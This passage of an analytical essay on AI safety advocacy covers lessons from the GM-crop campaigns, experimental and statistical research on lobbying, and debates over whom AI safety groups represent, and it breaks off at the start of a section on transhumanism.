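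The history of biotechnology gives little support to the popular explanation that Europeans are cautious about technology and Americans are not. An American city stopped recombinant DNA research in 1976. In 2001 Britain allowed scientists to create embryos for stem-cell research, while the US government refused even to pay for new cell lines. *Go Mobilize* also cites a 2013 study that found no significant difference between Europe and the United States in overall precaution across many hazards.

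American and European institutions differed more clearly. American agencies approved GM crops under existing laws, so campaigners had no vote in Congress to win. In Europe, ministers from national governments voted on each approval, and several of those governments depended on Green parties. Under the 1999 voting rules, France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to deny an approval the majority it needed. The European Commission could legally have approved the crops when ministers failed to decide, but it chose not to.

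Bad news seems to have had less effect where no sympathetic institution could act on it, and a food scare in the United States is rough evidence for this. In September 2000 a coalition that included Friends of the Earth found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. This was a much more direct failure of GM regulation than mad cow disease had been, and the European campaign was already famous, but Congress passed no new law.

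The other big difference is that American farmers would have lost money from a ban, because by 1999 they were already planting GM seed on about half of their soya land. Hardly any European farmers used it. If the European campaign had started five years later, it might have faced a farm lobby that also stood to lose money. The timing may therefore have mattered as much as the voting rules, and comparing two places isn't enough to separate their effects.

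### Applying the lessons to AI

Harrison wrote two essays in 2023 on whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development led by the United States. He discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. *Go Mobilize* treats GM crops as the best precedent, because they were profitable, powerful companies backed them, and no disaster had demonstrated their dangers. It finds several reasons for hope: small protests attracted a lot of publicity, events unrelated to any real harm could still turn public opinion, and activists beat a rich lobby. It advises AI protesters to look for allies such as artists, and to talk about injustice and name the companies responsible instead of quoting probabilities of extinction.

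The second essay looks at other technologies that governments or researchers have restricted. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates by how many percentage points protest and advocacy raised the chance of each restriction.

| Restriction | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 points |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet | 30 to 60 |
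| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards a nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Early national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |

If the GM moratorium had a 20% chance of happening without protests, for example, Harrison's range implies a 50% to 70% chance with them. The first version of the essay assumed that protests made each restriction certain, until a reader pointed out that this exaggerated their effect. The numbers are still guesses, and apart from GM crops, each case got only two to four hours of research. Harrison also chose cases in which the technology was restricted, so the table can't show how often protests fail.

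Harrison asks about a pause in the United States, but his evidence on GM crops comes from Europe. The American campaign against the same crops, by some of the same organisations, failed to stop them and won only a weak labelling law. That campaign is the better precedent for his question, and it is much less encouraging.

A local ban also achieved more against GM crops than it would against AI. French campaigners could keep GM maize out of France even while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of GM crops. But if a company in California builds a superhuman AI, a European ban does little for someone who fears losing control of it. Harrison recognises that a lasting pause would need an international agreement, but argues that American control over advanced chips could make a temporary pause possible without one. That makes it even more necessary for AI campaigners to succeed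 in the United States.

Customers would also be harder to recruit. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because shoppers got nothing from them, whereas people choose to use AI models. Harrison replies that a pause on new models wouldn't take away the old ones. That is true, but campaigners would still have nothing like a supermarket to pressure, as he largely accepts.

Some of the essay's reasons for hope no longer hold. In 2023 Harrison thought the AI lobby was probably no bigger than the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year. By 2025 outside lobbying firms were earning about $120 million a year from AI work, nearly three times the biotechnology figure after inflation. However, the essay was pessimistic mainly because protesters lacked political allies, and they now have more, though few of these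 allies support a full pause.

Readers of the essays raised a different objection, that most plant scientists consider Europe's restrictions a mistake. Harrison agreed. This affects who will help a campaign, though it doesn't make the tactics less effective. Few biotechnology researchers joined the campaign against GM crops, while many AI researchers have publicly warned about AI. Recombinant DNA is the closer precedent in that respect, but the experts who raised the alarm there later lobbied against the law. AI researchers might do the same if a bill put outsiders in charge of their work, though the biologists could also cite several years of reassuring results.

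Harrison was probably too pessimistic in doubting that American states could push each other towards stricter AI rules. His reason was that a company could move its headquarters from California to Texas. But Vermont's law applied to food sold in Vermont, so companies could not avoid it by moving, and national companies changed their labels to comply. A state AI law that covers any model offered to the state's residents could work the same way until Congress overrides it.

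## What statistical studies and experiments show about lobbying

The histories of nuclear power and biotechnology show how some lobbies won, but not how often lobbying works, because few people write about proposals that failed without attracting attention. Statistical studies can cover hundreds of proposals, including these. But their results are hard to interpret because groups choose what to lobby on, and may pick fights they expect to win or spend most when they are losing. The win records of the AI super PACs in 2026 were hard to interpret for the same reason. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators hear from a lobbyist, but they can usually test only an email or a meeting or two.

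### Money and the status quo

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues examined whether groups with more resources get what they want. They chose 98 policy issues at random from those that interest groups were working on in Washington, interviewed the main advocates, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. The status quo usually held. Neither lobbying budgets nor campaign donations predicted success, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether contacting legislators works. However, Kang (2015) notes in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* that better-resourced groups did somewhat better when defending the status quo.

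Defenders of existing policy have several advantages. Officials and the public can attend to only a few issues at once, so most proposals fail because they are ignored. A new law has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. They can also argue that its effects are unknown.

AI safety groups mostly want new laws, which are harder to pass than to block. On preemption the positions are reversed, because the industry needs Congress to act and the safety groups only need it to do nothing. This is a simple reason the industry could lose twice in 2025 despite spending far more.

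Money may still matter in lobbying even though its link to success is weak. If two sides each spend $10 million and the law stays the same, the spending seems to have achieved nothing, but either side might have lost if it had stopped spending. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. Baumgartner and colleagues suggested both explanations and were cautious about their own finding.

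### Small odds and large stakes

Kang tried to measure how much lobbying changes a proposal's chance of becoming law. The study covers energy policy in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. It tracks 538 policies instead of whole bills, because a policy can become law even if the bill that contains it fails. For example, one energy bill with a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress later included the credit in its bailout of the financial industry. Only 5 of the 445 bills in the study became law, but 45 of the policies did.

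Kang sorted 42 large energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Policies that all four lobbied on became law 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% for other policies. Most of this gap is probably because companies ignore proposals that are unlikely to pass.

Kang built a mathematical model to separate the effect of lobbying from the coalitions' choices about which policies to lobby on. In the model, a coalition lobbies only if it expects to gain more than it spends, and each extra dollar changes a policy's odds of passing by less than the one before. Kang then found the model values that best reproduced which policies the coalitions lobbied on, how much they spent in total, and what became law. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021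 to 0.415. Yet the coalitions' average returns on their spending were between 137% and 152%.

Lobbying can earn a high return even if it rarely changes the result, when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose a law would be worth $1 billion to an industry, and lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, from 8% to 8.1%. That increase is worth $1 million on average (0.1% of $1 billion). If the lobbying cost $400,000, the expected profit is $600,000, a return of 150%. The lobbying would change the result in only one such campaign out of a thousand.

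The real figures are similar. The average policy was worth an estimated $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. To earn a 146% return, that spending would need to raise the chance of success by only about 0.09 percentage points. By a standard rule of thumb, a simple comparison would need more than a million policies with lobbying and a million without it to detect such a small change.

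Kang therefore had to rely on the model, in which coalitions never lobby at an expected loss. The positive return is thus an assumption, and the data only help to estimate its size. If companies lobby out of habit, or because their lobbyists oversell their services, the true return could be much lower. Lobbying reports also don't show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang had to infer it.

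The model's estimates suggest that blocking a policy is easier than passing one. If nobody else lobbied, a coalition that spent $3 million could cut a policy's chances by up to 1.2 points but raise them by only 0.05. This fits the 2009 findings about the status quo, but the 1.2-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between blocking and passing disappears in another version of the model.

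Persistence rarely helped. Only two of the 493 failed policies became law in the next four years. Both were meant to prevent oil spills, and Congress passed them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Only opponents had lobbied on them in 2007 and 2008. Two cases are very few, but they match the nuclear history, in which an accident could bring about changes that years of argument had not.

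The study provides little evidence about campaigners. Environmental groups spent $35 million on lobbying in those two years, compared with $608 million for the energy sector, and Kang left them out of the model because they were so small. AI safety groups are more like these environmental groups than like coal companies. Kang also took the list of proposals as given, although lobbyists may have decided which ones legislators introduced. For that reason, in a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) warned readers not to conclude that banning lobbying would change little.

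*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) also found modest effects, this time on congressional votes about the environment, health care, immigration and trade. Conservative groups were more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts, as one would expect if lobbyists mostly help their allies. However, the study used campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, and many groups lobby without donating.

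### Donors get better meetings

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors find it easier to meet congressional officials. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of Congress to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, asking each to meet about a dozen local CREDO supporters who had all given money to political campaigns. Each office was randomly assigned an email that called the supporters either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents", and the emails were otherwise essentially the same.

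Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Offices that heard about donors were only slightly more likely to offer a meeting of any kind (48% against 43%), so the word "donors" mainly affected who the meeting was with.

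The emails didn't say that anyone had donated to that particular member, so the offices weren't simply repaying a favour. They may have hoped for a donation later. They may also have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue, which would be less troubling. The experiment can't distinguish these motives, and it involved one group, one party and one bill.

The study also provides almost no evidence about effects on policy. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and the House never voted on it. But the result suggests that election money can get attention for AI donors even in races where it changes no votes.

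Donors don't seem to get special treatment everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used requests for public records to test city governments in five states, and found no evidence that donors had better access. Officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, so they have less room to favour donors than a member of Congress, who can refuse a meeting for any reason.

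### Messages from constituents

Two experiments by the political scientist Daniel Bergan measured actual votes. In New Hampshire, supporters of a bill emailed randomly chosen state legislators. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that an average of about three emails per legislator increased votes for the bill by 20 percentage points. *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009) quotes Bergan as calling the effect "substantial".

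Bergan and a colleague then tested phone calls to legislators in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the calls increased support on the final vote by 11 to 12 points. Legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls each. The effect was no larger for those who got 65, so extra calls may soon stop adding support, though the experiment was too small to be sure.

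These are the largest effects on votes in this literature, and they come from a single bill in each of two states. New Hampshire is also an extreme case. Each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails amount to one per thousand constituents. A member of the US House represents roughly 760,000 people, so the same proportion would be about 760 emails, sent to an office that was already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013.

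*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the two experiments to larger legislatures and estimates that changing the result of a vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. It values the volunteers' time for the messages to Congress at $58 million, which its author would probably pay for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

That price covers only a changed vote, so it is too low an estimate for a law. In Kang's data, 72% of energy policies never reached the floor of either chamber, so there was no floor vote for messages to change. Both experiments also tested messages about a particular bill that was coming to a vote. ControlAI's form letter, as the essay describes it, expresses a general concern about extinction and contains no request for a particular bill, so neither experiment is good evidence about it.

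### Briefings from lobbyists

In experiments, lobbyists have been less successful than constituents at influencing legislators. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, persuaded three lobbyists to let chance decide which state legislators they briefed, and on which bills. The briefings gave facts about the policy, such as its costs, its legal history and the number of people it would help. The table shows how often legislators publicly supported the lobbyist's position.

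| Lobbyist | Legislators | Sign of support | Not briefed | Briefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 81, in a southern state | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| A college's own lobbyist, 2016 | 210, in a northern state | A tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The same lobbyist, 2017 | 206, in the same state | A tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| President of a college association, 2018 | 196, in the same state | A tweet | 0% | 0% |

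Chance could explain every one of the differences. The college's lobbyist asked every legislator in the study to tweet, briefed or not, so those two experiments tested only what the briefing added. Legislators who got a briefing on the same issue in both years were no more supportive than those who got none. The veterans' advocate met in person with 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so unread emails can't explain the result of that experiment.

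In a second arm of the advocate's experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings. Legislators in this arm supported 26.7% of the bills, and Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But two popular bills had by chance been assigned disproportionately to the staffer. Adjusting for this reduced the gain to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, which is too uncertain to establish an effect by itself. An earlier experiment with a staffer in the same legislature found a gain of about 5 points, so the conclusion may still be right. If so, AI fellows who work inside an office could have more influence than lobbyists who visit it.

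This evidence is too limited to conclude that lobbying doesn't work. The bills were already drafted, so the experiments missed the stage at which a lobbyist can suggest a clause. The northern experiments left out party leaders, who matter most to a bill's progress, partly because the college's lobbyist was unwilling to leave contact with them to chance. Choosing legislators at random also prevents lobbyists from picking their allies and helping them, which Hall and Deardorff think is what lobbyists do best.

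The experiments were also too small to rule out modest effects, and they could not have detected one the size of Kang's. The adjusted estimate for the veterans' advocate is a fall of 1.2 points, but the margin of error includes a rise of nearly 3 points.

Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In the other, lobbying a legislator's staff member changed the legislator's position only when the lobbyist took the staff member out to dinner. Personal relationships may matter more than the facts in a briefing, and an experiment that lasts a few weeks is a poor way to test their effect.

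### Emails about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to AI safety lobbying, though it measured an outcome much easier to obtain than a vote. Working with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and a control group got only basic information about the organisation. The stories included competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

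Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control emails. It made no difference whether the message presented AI as an ethical or an economic issue. Offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy. Many more states have dealt with AI since then, so the same emails might get a weaker response today.

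"Engagement" meant clicking on a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar, according to the researchers' account on The Living Library. The percentages are relative increases. If 50 out of 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean 67 responses. Some of those clicks would come from staff whose legislator never saw the email, and others from people who read the story and disagreed with it. A click is useful to a group that the offices have never heard of, but much more has to happen before it affects a vote.

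The stories also provide little evidence of how legislators respond to warnings of extinction. They were about rivalry with China and a wrongful arrest, which are familiar political subjects, while loss of control over AI was unfamiliar in most statehouses when the study appeared. ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy disagreed about how to open a meeting, and a similar experiment could help settle the question by giving some offices the extinction argument and others the case for audits.

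### Evidence in comments on AI rules

Lobbying continues after a law passes, when agencies write the detailed rules. A US agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider written comments from the public. Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a rule by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

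Businesses cited less than any other type of organisation, though individuals cited even less. For comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Only 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made more than half of all self-citations.

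This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators with published evidence, but it is weaker evidence against regulatory capture in general. A company that explains how its own model behaves may tell an agency something nobody else knows without citing a source. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and more than three times as many legal sources. Businesses also submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter, so citing less in each comment doesn't mean they supplied little in total.

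Tran and colleagues couldn't test whether the evidence changed any rules, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on federal rules of all kinds, comes closer to measuring influence. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time. *DOCKET* also found that comments written by language models mostly repeat points made by governments and industry, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. A small group that uses AI to keep up with corporate lawyers could therefore repeat its opponents' arguments.

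### How all the results can be right

An email can greatly increase attention while barely changing the law, because attention is only the beginning of a long process.

| Outcome | Study | Estimated effect | Why the law may stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Schiff and Schiff | 28% to 34% more engagement | The reader may disagree or do nothing |
| Access | Kalla and Broockman | Top-level meetings at 12.5% of offices instead of 2.4% | The meeting may change nobody's mind |
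| Public support | Camp and colleagues | No detectable effect | Co-sponsors and tweets don't pass bills |
| Votes | Bergan | 11 to 20 points more support | Most proposals never get a vote |
| Final policy | Kang | 0.05 points on average | Opponents cancel part of the effect |

Suppose a campaign of constituents' messages changes the result of one floor vote in 20. If only 28% of proposals reach the floor, as in Kang's data, the campaign changes the floor result for 1.4% of proposals. If half of those then fail in the other chamber or are vetoed, it changes the final outcome for 0.7%. Opponents running a similar campaign could reduce that to 0.1%. The messages could therefore work well on individual legislators and still hardly change the law, although a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion benefit would be worth $1 million on average.

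Some of the results may also be wrong. Small experiments attract more attention when they find something striking, such as a 20-point effect from three emails, than when they find nothing. The Michigan effect was smaller even though legislators there heard from many more people.

There are also no experiments yet on who gets to change a bill's draft, although rewriting was the stage that mattered most for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

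## What interviews and surveys show about whom AI safety groups represent

Most AI safety groups have no members who could vote out their leaders, which raises the question of whom they represent. Some critics say they represent the big AI companies, while others say they represent a few rich donors and the movement around them. Still others object mainly to the message, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now.

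### Serving the AI companies

Marc Andreessen, whose firm later helped fund Leading the Future, applied the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in 2023. He said on a podcast that some people sincerely want AI rules but that big companies are exploiting them to get "a government-protected cartel", so that a newcomer would need "fleets of lawyers" to enter the business (Confino, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, 2023). He thought the same companies also wanted protection from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. His firm wouldn't say which companies he meant.

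David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, did name one. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

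Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker had said on Sacks's podcast that Dario Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker had heard this only secondhand. Even if Amodei said it, the remark would show great ambition, but it would not show that Anthropic wants regulation to achieve it.

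Andreessen and Sacks both invest in technology companies, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives or on anyone acting in bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that rules written for one technology tend to entrench the companies that already lead it, because legislators know too little about a fast-changing field to write good rules and the leading companies are the best organised to help them. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general laws on fraud, injury and contracts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that a rule aimed at today's most advanced models will eventually cover small firms, because the same capabilities keep getting cheaper. California and New York largely avoided that problem by limiting the main duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

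An academic version of the charge almost reverses Andreessen's. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use their own safety work to prevent binding laws. A company tests its models and promises to take precautions if the tests reveal a dangerous ability. It presents the tests as rigorous, so that the promise looks sufficient, but it also describes the science of testing as very young, so that governments will pay for more research before they legislate. Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 called the state of that science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge don't say the tests are useless, and a test can protect the public while also helping a company avoid a law.

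The leading companies should be asking for demanding rules if Andreessen is right, and for weak or voluntary ones if Yew and Judge are right. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely what companies want. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

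Most of them feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business, a reason that is now out of date. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars, which is still a good point about the most advanced models but a weaker one about small models.

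Interviewees named agenda-setting most often as a channel of industry influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, a company can publish its own safety policy, which legislators then use as the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence through academics in 10. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because their competitors would then have to spend as much. Anthropic made nearly the same argument for SB 53.

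Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. The interviewees would have struggled to agree on when that had happened, since they listed 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. The sample was small and partly based on referrals. The study dealt only with companies' influence, so it can't show whether safety groups have too much.

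Later research also describes companies mostly resisting rules. Researchers at four universities found 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in news articles about major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common justifications they found was that regulation stifles innovation. News articles are a biased source because journalists are more likely to report a company fighting a law than quietly helping to write one.

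The record on actual bills is better evidence, and it favours Yew and Judge. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that much of the technology industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might" even though it covered very few models. Anthropic got SB 1047 loosened, supported the milder SB 53, and later circulated a federal bill that safety advocates thought too weak. A company trying to keep out newcomers would have reason to want small developers covered, but on SB 53 the requests to cover them came from trade associations that opposed the bill.

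Anthropic may still want exactly as much regulation as suits it, but this criticism applies to the advocacy groups only as far as they depend on the company. It is most plausible for Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, and makes little sense for ControlAI, PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute, whose demands would stop Anthropic from building its most advanced products.

### A small network of donors and believers

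Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members came to believe that preventing an AI catastrophe was one of the best ways to do that. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, described the movement as "an overwhelmingly white male group" with "alarming levels of influence". Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, also accused it of starting a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The movement was already under scrutiny because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by one of its biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed the month before.

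*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how this network reproduces itself, looking at its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. It illustrates the result with an imaginary computer science student who gets moral views, technical reading and a choice of career from the same community. The student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* there, and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that forum members have posted.

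Ahmed and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't properly judge the community's claims about AI without understanding this culture. They also note that the community survived the loss of Bankman-Fried's fund, which had spread a lot of money through it in 2022. This suggests that it didn't depend on a single donor, though it still had other very rich donors.

This is a good account of the core of the movement, but it doesn't measure how many AI safety lobbyists belong to it. Forums and prize competitions attract the most committed people, so a study based on them is unlikely to include a former congressman such as Brad Carson or a Tea Party organiser such as Brendan Steinhauser. The network's shared background doesn't show whether its members' warnings are true, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence, because they learned from each other.

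People close to the movement have made similar criticisms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities. This freed them from academia's constraints but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

The groups usually reply that they have outgrown their origins. The Horizon Institute, for instance, said it did not select fellows for their beliefs. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They want political alliances much larger than a niche philosophy could attract. A critic could fairly call this only a change of label, since the same people may still be running the same organisations with the same funding.

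The long list of SB 53's supporters showed that AI safety groups have real alliances. But donors have more power over the groups than allies do, since an ally can only refuse to sign the next letter, while a donor can close a group by withdrawing funding. The Center for AI Policy closed when its funders lost interest. This suggests that the groups have broad support for particular demands but answer to very few people. Guardrails Alliance is a partial exception, because the teachers' unions that help fund it have members of their own.

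It is fair to criticize AI safety groups for depending on a few rich donors. But Leading the Future, which opposes them, also depends on a few rich donors, so this criticism doesn't show that their opponents are more representative.

### Extinction and present harms

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. It called such stories "fearmongering" and "not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial. The worry is that time, money and sympathy are limited, so a legislator who spends a year on superintelligence may never get round to an algorithm that wrongly denies people benefits.

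Critics also object to how warnings of catastrophe frame the subject. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that democratic questions and trade-offs get lost when people treat AI as a purely technological problem. Yew and Judge give the example of companies advertising methods in which one AI system trains another to behave well, which draws attention away from the many people whose labour the systems still depend on. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that a focus on chatbots and image generators let police and military uses of AI escape notice.

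*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and it is unclear why more investment would make people care less about discrimination. The analysis notes that AI companies seem quite worried about present harms, because these damage their brands.

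Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines came from real articles that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

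The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

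Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. If it also distracted them from present harms, the other three rows should be negative, but only one figure is. That fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in June with a larger American sample. Of the increases in those rows, only the one in February was significant after the same correction. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence against a large distraction effect, but they don't show that extinction headlines make people worry more about present harms.

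The surveys can't settle whether attention to one AI risk comes at the expense of others, because participants rated each risk separately and could worry about all of them at once. Newspapers and committees have limited space and time, so they have to choose which risks to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes between personal concern and institutional attention, and treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

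Whether talk of extinction distracts a legislature from present harms also depends on whether total attention to AI grows. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it devotes three of them to extinction instead, seven remain for present harms. But if fear of extinction persuades it to hold 20 hearings, six of them about extinction, present harms get 14, four more than before. Someone could count actual hearings before and after the open letters of 2023, though ChatGPT's release a few months earlier would make it hard to identify the cause of any change.

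The safety groups' record in Congress gives the critics only limited support. The 2025 moratorium they campaigned against would have blocked state laws on present harms as well as on catastrophe, and ARI also works on present harms. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the movement's main victories, do very little about present harms.

### Agreement, membership and votes

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, reported in April 2025 that 58% of US adults worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it going too far. That October, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, released a poll with its superintelligence statement. In that poll, 64% of respondents wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute chose the question, and most respondents had probably thought little about superhuman AI beforehand.

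People can also want regulation for different reasons than the safety groups do. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed Americans in June 2024 and found that even those who had just read about extinction thought existential harm much less likely than immediate harm such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. A safety group that cites a majority for "regulating AI" may therefore be counting many people who mainly want protection for their jobs.

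Telling a pollster that you agree takes little effort. If 64% of American adults agree with the Future of Life Institute, that is about 170 million people. Tens of thousands of people, some of them in other countries, signed its statement in the first days, which is fewer than one for every thousand Americans who agree. Even fewer people join a group or give money to one.

Support can also fade when opponents advertise, as it did for California's GM labelling measure. The New Yorkers who backed the RAISE Act in polls never had to vote on it after a similar campaign, so nobody knows how firm their support was.

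Judging by the NBC exit poll, voters seemed to care about AI by November 2026. But the poll's question combined AI with data centres, and many people feel differently about the two. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill from a local data centre may have no opinion on whether a model could escape human control.

Votes are stronger evidence of public support than survey answers, and opponents of data centres won nearly all of that year's local ballot measures, though some may not have been binding. The votes were held in places where the issue was already contentious, and many voters elsewhere might welcome the tax revenue. AI safety groups can look for allies among the voters who opposed data centres, but they can't claim to represent them.

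Polls and interviews cannot show who changed a law. Interviewees can describe the dinners, meetings and drafts they know about, but not what a legislator would have done without them. Polls found majorities for stricter rules in years when Congress passed none, so public support isn't enough to pass a law. When a legislator votes with the majority, a safety group may have persuaded them, or the legislator may have read the polls. Interviews with staff who worked on a particular bill would be more useful if researchers could check the answers against dated drafts and emails, which legislators rarely release.

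### Longer lives and enhanced minds

Transhumanists start with less public sympathy. In 2013 Pew asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said they would want such treatments, and 56% said they would not, yet about two thirds thought most other people would. Respondents may have pictured decades of extra frailty, or may not have wanted to sound greedy.

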